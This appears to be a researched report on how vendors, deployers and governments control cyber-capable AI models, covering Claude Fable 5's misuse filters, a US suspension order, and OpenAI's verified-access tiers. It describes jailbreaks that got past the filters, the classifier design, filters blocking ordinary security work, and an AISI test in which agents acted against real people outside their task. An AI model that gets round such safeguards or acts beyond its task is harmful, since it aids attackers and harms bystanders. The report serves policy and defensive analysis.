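# Access controls and guardrails for cyber-capable AI models: vendor safeguards and organisations' own policies

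## What cyber-capable AI models do, and who controls their use

A cyber-capable AI model can find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, or carry out a multi-step intrusion with little human help. Models from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, are among the strongest at the end of 2026. A company that sells access to its models over the internet, as these two do, is called the vendor here (laws usually call it the developer or the provider). The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work or builds it into a product, such as a bank that checks payment software with it or a security firm that tests clients' networks. Vendors limit what their models will do and for whom. Deployers may add their own rules, and governments have begun to write rules for both. People disagree about which of these parties should bear most of the responsibility for preventing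 misuse.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

Suppose an online shop lets customers view their past orders, but its program does not check that an order belongs to the person requesting it. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. A script that requests other people's orders and saves their names and addresses is an exploit. The patch, perhaps one added line, corrects the program, but it protects the shop only once somebody installs it. A flaw that becomes public usually gets a numbered entry, a CVE, in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. A flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about is a zero-day, because they have had no days to fix it.

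If somebody pastes the shop's code into an AI model and asks it to find the flaws, the request could come from the shop's own developer, who wants to write the patch, or from a thief with a copy of the code. Both would use the same words, and both would need to know where the check is missing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses nearly the same request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", as an example of one that could lead to a repair or to a break-in. The word "my" doesn't prove ownership, since anyone can type it, and much software is open source, so an attacker can download the code lawfully. The request is dual-use because it can serve defence or attack, depending on who asks and whose system it concerns, and the text of the request doesn't establish either of these.

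Later steps are more offensive, but defenders need them too. A security team may want a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious or to confirm that a patch fixes it. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission. Vendors cannot know a user's intentions, so they set rules by activity. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable is available to anyone and has strong cyber safeguards, while Claude Mythos has looser ones and is available to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, every Fable user may look for vulnerabilities in source code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, lists penetration testing and exploit generation among the tasks that Fable 5.2 blocks.

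### What the strongest models can do

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives two cyber scores for the current model. On CVE Rediscovery, a test covering 1,829 vulnerabilities that were already public, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. On CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1.

The security-testing firm Irregular built CyScenarioBench because older tests set short, separate tasks, and a model can do well on each task but still fail to combine them. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how the firm studies real incidents, maps the attackers' decisions as a branching tree, and builds a new simulated company around that tree, with working websites, defensive monitoring and simulated employees. The model has to complete the whole attack, recovering from its own errors along the way. Irregular keeps the scenarios private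 so that models cannot have learned them in training, and it acknowledges that no simulation reproduces the complexity of a live network.

Anthropic's page also lists a score of 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on CyScenarioBench, but according to a footnote, each laboratory's scores are based on its own set of tasks. The gap between 76% and 61% is therefore very weak evidence of which company has the stronger model. Comparisons between one company's successive models are better evidence, provided the tasks stayed the same, and they show clear improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a study carried out with OpenAI, reports that the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

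CVE Rediscovery has a different weakness, which is that its flaws were public before the test, so a model may have seen some of them in training. OpenAI had the same concern about ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write exploits for known flaws, and on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company assembled 20 more recent high-severity flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it discovered and used two zero-days during the test.

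Results on real products are more mixed. Each challenge in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite sets a goal against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, and the testers plant no flaws. GPT-6 Astra reached the goal in 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top grade, "Elite". Irregular concluded that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, meaning systems whose defenders have closed off the usual ways in.

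OpenAI reached a more alarming conclusion from its own expert-led tests. Astra built a complete attack against a hardened browser, ending with commands running on the underlying computer. OpenAI therefore rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first it has placed at that level. A model qualifies if it can either find zero-days and build working exploits for them across many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's and Irregular's conclusions may differ because of the targets each tester chose or how much the experts contributed.

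The most recent result supports OpenAI's reading. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which follows many defensive best practices and has no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration in the test. More important for the question of control, AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the figures describe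 what the models can do rather than the service OpenAI's ordinary customers get.

Defenders use the same abilities. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Pogorelec that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in scans of the Firefox browser for vulnerabilities. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. Users can now patch these flaws, but attackers can also read about them, which puts unpatched systems at risk.

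### The points of control, and who holds them

Control begins in training, when the vendor trains the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords. Only the vendor can do this. The model can judge a request only from the conversation, so a user can lie or try a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Vendors do not rely on training alone because some requests still get through.

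Misuse classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests to the model and its outputs, and block those they classify as dangerous. The vendor controls these as well as the model, and through them it can see the request, any attached files and the answer, but nothing outside the conversation. A classifier that errs towards caution blocks some harmless requests, known as false positives. Anthropic acknowledged that it had chosen a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 that would block some benign work.

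Account checks let a vendor adjust a model's safeguards for each user. Under verified access, which OpenAI and Anthropic both offer, the vendor checks a user's identity and purpose and then relaxes the safeguards. Checks can also lead to tighter safeguards. OpenAI, for example, has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers risky. The vendor learns the customer's identity and stated purpose, but much less about which systems an approved customer later uses the model on.

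Vendors monitor accounts over time because some misuse shows up only across days of activity, in a series of requests that each look innocent. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the company may respond by blocking an output, sending the prompt to a less capable model, or referring the case for enforcement, which combines automated and human review. Monitoring gives a vendor a wider view than its other controls, and it depends on keeping records. Anthropic by default retains the traffic of its Mythos models for 30 days. This is a problem for customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the vendor discards prompts and responses after processing them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns corporate buyers that safety monitoring is now close to "potential government visibility".

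Users often get access to a model through a company other than its vendor. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra directly and through the cloud services Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reports that Microsoft offers Fable 5 in its Foundry service and in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The intermediary holds the customer's contract and account, and can close the account. Its arrangement with the vendor determines how much of the traffic it sees and how much it passes on. It can also control use by deciding what the product is for. Anthropic does this with its own product, Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and tracks the repairs. Enterprise customers who have not passed the vetting for Mythos can still use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, because the product confines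 the model to defensive work.

The deployer controls the rest. This matters most when the model works as an agent, taking actions through tools over many steps, because someone has to decide which tools and passwords the agent gets, which machines it can reach over the network, which actions need a person's approval, and what gets logged. The deployer can see all of this, but the vendor sees little of it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how one organisation changed its controls after agents in one of its cyber tests took action against real people, outside their task. AISI tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring test runs in real time, and reconsidered how it designs the tests.

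These controls fit together awkwardly because one party controls the model and another knows whether a task is authorised. Suppose a penetration tester asks a model to attack a server. The vendor sees the request and can stop it, but rarely knows whether the server's owner has agreed. The tester's employer has the signed contract, but cannot retrain the model or switch off a classifier that has misjudged the job. A deployer's limits restrain its own staff and agents, but a criminal group is under no pressure to adopt any, so malicious users can be restrained only by controls that someone else holds.

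Vendor safeguards disappear when a model is open-weight. Anyone can download its parameters and run it without the vendor checking their account or monitoring their traffic, and a user with some skill can train the refusals away. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A commentary that RUSI, a British defence think tank, published after the first Mythos model appeared describes a class of capability that is likely to spread, rather than a single model that could be contained.

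### Four answers

People give four answers to the question of whether the vendor's safeguards are enough and, if not, who has to supply the rest. Some organisations hold more than one of these views.

One view is that the vendor's controls are decisive. Only the vendor can apply safeguards to every user of a closed model, honest or not, and it can change them for all users at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) takes this position, stating that Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer the model to everyone. But OpenAI, another vendor, conceded in December 2025 that no system can guarantee complete prevention without severely affecting defensive work.

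Others hold that organisations need their own rules, because most of what makes an action legitimate or reckless can be seen only from inside the organisation. These rules form an AI governance policy, which sets out who may use AI, on which data and systems, and with what approval, logging and means of stopping it. AISI's conduct reflects this view. After the incident with its agents, it paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had strengthened its own security. The case for internal rules is strongest for accidents and careless employees, but such rules do little to stop an attacker who rents the same model.

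Those who think restriction mainly hurts defenders point to false positives. They argue that defenders identify themselves and accept a refusal, while attackers lie, find a jailbreak or turn to an open-weight model. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, takes a mild form of this view in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), saying that "every single team" must be able to secure its systems. Some of OpenAI's security partners had complained that earlier models refused dual-use questions. OpenAI still verifies users before it loosens the safeguards, so his disagreement with the first view is over how much to restrict and whom. The argument is stronger when attackers have good alternatives, and the narrowing gap that AISI measured counts in its favour.

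Finally, some say public rules must assign the duties, because a vendor and a deployer who divide them by contract can each leave the costly part to the other, and because the people whose systems an intruder damages have no contract with either. The European Union's lawmakers took this view in the AI Act of 2024, which sets separate obligations for providers and deployers.

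## Claude Fable 5: misuse filters and the US order that took the model offline

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented example of relying on a vendor's safeguards. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with stricter misuse filters than any it had used before. Three days later, a US government order led the company to switch Fable 5 off for every customer until 1 July. While defending its filters, Anthropic explained in unusual detail how they work and how they hinder honest users. Outside testers, some of them working for governments, have also tried to break the filters.

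### One model under two names

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its first Mythos model too dangerous for general sale and offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. About 200 organisations had access before Fable 5 came out, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. Anthropic hoped to offer the same level of ability to everybody once its safeguards were strong enough, and the public version followed in less than three months, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before the launch the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards.

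At the June launch, Glasswing members got Mythos 5, with the cyber filters lifted, and everyone else got Fable 5. Fable's filters screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When the filters flag a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal.

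A test in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, shows roughly how much ability this switch removes. Anthropic asked its models to write working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. When the filters flag a public user's request to Fable for an exploit, the user therefore gets help from a model that succeeds about a tenth as often. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, which was already on sale. That conclusion depends on the filters working, because the model still has the stronger abilities.

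### How the filters sort requests

The filters work in two stages. A small detector, called a probe, screens all traffic for signs of misuse, using the numbers that Claude computes internally as it processes a conversation. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model that Anthropic has trained as a classifier. This second check is slower, but it runs on only a small part of the traffic. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation.

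Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful cyber conversations. It added variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, and then attacks generated by its own automated testing systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, since these would allow abuse on a large scale. On ExploitBench, the test of exploit writing, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Fable worked for an average of 27 turns, out of a possible 300, before the filters stopped it, perhaps because the early steps of writing an exploit look much like ordinary debugging.

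After the relaunch in July, Anthropic published a list of what the filters should and should not block. It has four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known defenders |
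| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic's prohibited-use category includes some routine defensive work. For example, defenders regularly practise evading security software, but Anthropic blocks requests for help with this because attackers gain far more from it. The high-risk category is harder to justify to security professionals because it covers much of their daily work. Anthropic acknowledged that only context distinguishes legitimate requests in this category from harmful ones. The filters block both because they lack that context.

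Anthropic also wants the filters to block searches for vulnerabilities that only Fable could find. It wants Fable to find those that many models can find, on the long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing what to fix. This rule is difficult to apply because it is hard to tell how well hidden a flaw is until somebody has found it. Anthropic relaxed the rule in September with Fable 5.1.

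No classifier categorises every request correctly, so Anthropic adds a safety margin by setting its classifiers to block ambiguous requests and some that are probably harmless, as well as harmful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores each request's danger out of 100, and that most dangerous requests score above 60. Blocking everything above 60 would miss a dangerous request that scores 55. Lowering the threshold to 40 would catch it, but would also block many harmless requests that score between 40 and 60. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

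The margin also makes many jailbreaks less useful. Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how far they get past the filters. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the margin, and that request was very probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a class of dangerous behaviours, so an attacker could reuse the same method at each step of an intrusion. At the end of June, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor.

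### What the safety margin costs

A good classifier can still block many harmless requests. As an invented example, suppose that users send 1,000,000 requests about cybersecurity, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious. If the classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones, it stops 990 malicious requests and 49,950 harmless ones.

It therefore stops 990 malicious requests and misses 10. It also blocks 5% of the 999,000 benign requests, which is 49,950. Only about 2% of the 50,940 requests it blocks are malicious.

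Most blocks are wrongful because malicious requests are rare. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 99.9% would stop nine more malicious requests, but still only about 2% of blocks would be correct. Cutting wrongful blocks from 5% to 1% of harmless requests would raise that share to about 9% and spare almost 40,000 harmless requests. A vendor can make both improvements only by building a classifier that distinguishes the two groups more reliably. With its existing classifier, it can only trade one error for the other, and a wider margin would block more than the current 49,950 harmless requests in order to miss fewer than the current 10 malicious ones.

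Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed request could do. Interrupting fifty programmers may be justified if it stops an attack on a hospital. But if the attacker could have got the same help from a weaker model, interrupting the programmers wastes their time without making anyone safer. Much of the dispute over Fable in June was about which of these situations applied.

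The figure of 10 missed requests also overstates the classifier's effectiveness, because an attacker can reword a blocked request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. Real attempts are not independent, and a hundred blocked requests in a row should draw attention to an account. This is one reason Anthropic combines its classifiers with monitoring.

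Anthropic has published one related figure from real use: the filters came into play in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions at launch. That figure covers sessions on every subject and includes correct blocks, so it cannot replace the 5% in the example. Security professionals met the filters far more often. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. SC Media reported that Matt Suiche, another security veteran, set off the filters with a request to write secure code. Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use, so by the company's definition this was a false positive.

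Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune (2026) that the filters might block some benign requests at first, but that the company had wanted to make the model generally available as soon as it safely could. She told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Within three days of the launch, the US government had received a report from researchers at Amazon, which resells Claude models through its cloud service, AWS. The researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that, according to the administration, Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

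The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had presented only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

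The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic could see what users asked and change what the model would answer, but neither ability helped it comply with a rule about citizenship.

Anthropic disputed the reason for the order from the first evening, arguing that Amazon's technique had found only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find. Over the next two weeks, it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and ran a proper comparison, in which Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Its later account also mentioned the exploit code, which its 12 June statement had left out. Every model that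 Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

If the comparison is right, the shutdown denied attackers almost nothing, because they could have got the same results from other models. The company made the comparison itself while its best product was off the market. But it named the models, so anyone with access to them and to Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Officials had less information when they acted. They had evidence that a filter had failed three days after launch, and they could not yet know how much else would get past it in the same way.

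The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic that their talks had made "significant progress". His letter allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5 had fewer filters than Fable 5, so for the next four days the government put more trust in knowing who the users were than in filtering their requests.

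The controls on Fable ended on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. The model came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working closely with the government. In more than 99% of cases, the classifier blocks the technique that Amazon reported, but that figure covers one known method and gives little indication of how well the filters would block a new one. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique had enabled only routine defensive work, so the company made the filters stricter for everyone to block something it did not consider dangerous.

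Even so, the episode supports the case for vendor safeguards in one respect. Less than three weeks after the order, every Fable user had the new filter without having to install it, agree to it or know about it. Neither a deployer's policy nor a measure applied to a model that people had already downloaded could have done this.

### Doubts about the order, and what customers lost

The government never published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has used such letters fairly regularly, mostly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular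 Chinese buyers. A letter covering every foreign national, including those living in the United States, had no precedent.

It was also unclear why the order applied only to Anthropic, when other vendors' models could do what Amazon had described. Some observers suspected that the administration was targeting the company, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Just Security suggested that Commerce could settle the matter by publicly explaining the threat and how a company could remove it. It added that without broader safety rules, the department might be limited to private, one-off orders like this one.

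Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear and fair rules and a technical basis. It objected to recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak, arguing that every safeguard in the industry has one and that no frontier vendor could release a new model under that standard.

Customers who had no part in the dispute lost the service. Subscribers had expected to use Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June but had it for only three days. Companies that had built the model into their products faced interruptions even if all their staff were American. Glasswing members, who used Mythos 5 to defend important software, lost access for at least two weeks. Axios reported uncertainty among US allies, whose own cyber capabilities had suffered from the loss.

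In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, lawyers at the US firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Under US export law, giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology can count as an export, even if the employee works in the United States. According to the lawyers, customers therefore had to find every tool, agent and automated process that might call either model, and work out which foreign staff or contractors could reach the models, directly or indirectly.

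Switching to another model was not simple either. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check before switching whether their internal policies, client commitments and data rules allowed the substitute, and to record when they had suspended access and what they had used instead. Anthropic could not do this for them because it did not know who was employed where or which product depended on which model, so an organisation without a list of its AI systems would have had to start compiling one on a Friday evening.

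### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that people had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below.

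The level depends on four scores. Capability gain measures how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, and the highest score goes to output that would significantly speed up even an expert. Breadth measures how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for. Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, so a jailbreak that works at the first try scores high. Discoverability is high if the technique is already public, and zero if finding it took months of specialist work or a trusted researcher has kept it secret.

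The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They may raise it, for instance, if the vendor cannot fix the problem quickly or if the jailbreak has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software. If capability gain is zero, assessors stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrated this rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used piece of software, which became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today is rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains nothing.

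Amazon's finding would probably score at or near zero on this scale, if Anthropic was right that much weaker models could do the same. That score would have given officials a reason to leave Fable online, which is what Anthropic wanted. The harm that a jailbreak adds is still a sensible thing to measure, but capability gain, the score with the most influence, needs an assessor with access to many models and no stake in the answer.

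The scale also measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, which is narrower than how dangerous it is. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a jailbreak that was serious in June could drop to CJS-0 by the following winter because attackers had acquired the same ability elsewhere.

To find jailbreaks sooner, Anthropic opened a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws to companies. Anyone may submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. They may publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may report it to other vendors whose models it affects. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* welcomed this openness but noted that the programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks. Most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their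 disclosure programmes.

### What outside testers found

The Commerce Department, which had issued the order, tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI examined the original Fable filters and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The UK's AISI had more success in breaking them. Within a few hours of testing the launch version of Fable 5, it had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, it had extended the method to malicious tasks in which the model used tools over several steps. It did not get the model to carry out a long attack from start to finish. AISI warned against reading too much into these times, since it had little time for the tests and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task.

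Larger numbers of less specialised testers achieved less. In a public competition with rewards, participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, and only two that worked on specific tasks, both fairly simple ones. A private competition with 2,000 submissions produced none. The testing firm 10a Labs failed in 20 hours to get ransomware from Opus 4.8 running behind Fable's filters. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, used the same combination to exploit a Firefox vulnerability after five days, although Anthropic said the filters were an earlier version. An outside partner that Anthropic did not name tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests, and Fable complied with none.

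Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could make up to 400 moves and backtrack whenever the filters blocked it. It succeeded in 5.4% of its attempts against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, and the company had not seen a jailbreak succeed on more realistic ones. This is good evidence that the new filters were better than the old ones, but weaker evidence of how they would hold up against an attacker with weeks to spend and a large reward at stake. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that the filters were "speed bumps rather than barricades" for such attackers.

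Anthropic's aim is similar to what Maor describes. At launch, it acknowledged that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak, and hoped to make the remaining ones so slow and expensive that it would notice an attacker before much harm was done. The tests support the company by that standard, because testers found ways to get partly past the safeguards, but none of the published results describes a method that carried a long attack from start to finish.

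When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic reported that its filters produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to be triggered than those on Claude Opus 5, another of its public models. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, though on the CJS scale this would not rule out one of high severity.

### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his view that the classifiers were not good enough for stronger models. The company had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

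Some coverage confused this pause on releases with another decision in the same essay. Anthropic was also delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, as Lotz (2026) explained in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. No security incident had prompted that delay. The pause on releases has no fixed length and depends on the classifiers.

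Anthropic conceded with this decision that filters good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next. In June it had presented its classifiers as the reason it could sell a Mythos-class model to the public. A more capable model makes each malicious request that gets through more harmful, even if the classifiers miss no more of them than before. The company could have widened the safety margin again, but that would have blocked even more legitimate work. Holding the model back until the classifiers improve avoids both problems, but Anthropic loses sales and defenders wait longer for better tools.

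Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Its pause on releasing its next model is strong evidence that a vendor will sometimes act on doubts about its own filters. But the pause is voluntary, and Anthropic both sets the standard and judges when it has met it. Amodei seems to accept that this is not enough, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits.

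The pause does not bind anyone else either. In early June, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release Mythos-class models with weaker protections within six to twelve months, which means between December 2026 and June 2027.

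## Verified access for defenders at OpenAI and Anthropic

Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic is meant to let defenders do work that the filters on public models would block. Both companies started small in the first half of 2026 and now run several tiers. The higher tiers allow more offensive work but require more evidence from applicants and tighter account security.

### How OpenAI's programme grew

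OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 as a pilot based on identity checks. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme. In April the company added tiers and gave the highest one access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work. According to Axios, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's first Mythos model at the time.

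GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May for the top access tier. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained the model mainly to be more permissive than the ordinary GPT-5.5, and did not expect it to be much more capable.

OpenAI introduced its current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Blue gives approved users the general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as analysing malware or confirming that a patch works. Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity and covers authorised penetration testing and exploit development.

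Blue removed the classifier's blocks on GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's trained refusals in place. OpenAI measured the effect with a set of requests about advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new Red model, completed 95.0%. Security researchers had complained about refusals from its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed 57.3%.

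OpenAI reserves requests of this kind for Red, so the test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence. It does explain why the company trains separate cyber models, since lifting a filter gains little if the model still refuses. Despite its special training, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports.

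Blue has covered a smaller share of OpenAI's models as they have become stronger. By the end of November, OpenAI's Daybreak help page listed relaxed safeguards under Blue for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models. On GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue users get the same safeguards as the general public, and only organisations with Red approval can have them relaxed. GPT-6 Cyber requires its own additional approval.

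### One request at each level

In May OpenAI illustrated its levels of access with a single request. The user asked for a working demonstration of a critical flaw in widely used software for building websites, and a document explaining it. The flaw had been public for five months.

With the default safeguards, either the chat was flagged as a possible cybersecurity risk, or GPT-5.5 declined to write the demonstration and offered something safer, such as a tool that checks which version of the software a company runs. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the demonstration and built a deliberately vulnerable test server, so the user could run the demonstration without touching anyone else's system.

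The user then asked for a test against a live website, giving only its address. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered to help check systems that the user's organisation owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to the request, wrote a tool for use against the address, and tested it on a practice server.

The second request included no proof that the website's owner had agreed to a test. OpenAI let the more permissive model comply because it had already vetted the account and the customer had promised to test only authorised systems. At the top tier, then, OpenAI relies on the customer's word that the owner has given permission, because its filters cannot verify this.

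The three levels in the example correspond roughly to today's standard access, Blue and Red. OpenAI picked the example for an announcement, so it shows how the models are meant to behave but gives little evidence of how consistently they do so. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* suggests that new customers try the same request to check that their access works. It warns that a refusal does not prove that access is missing, because some safeguards still apply after approval.

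### Switches, security keys and failed checks

A company that applies for Daybreak first fills in a form. Persona, an identity-checking firm, then verifies the business, and OpenAI decides whether the company is eligible and suitable. Among other factors, OpenAI considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue.

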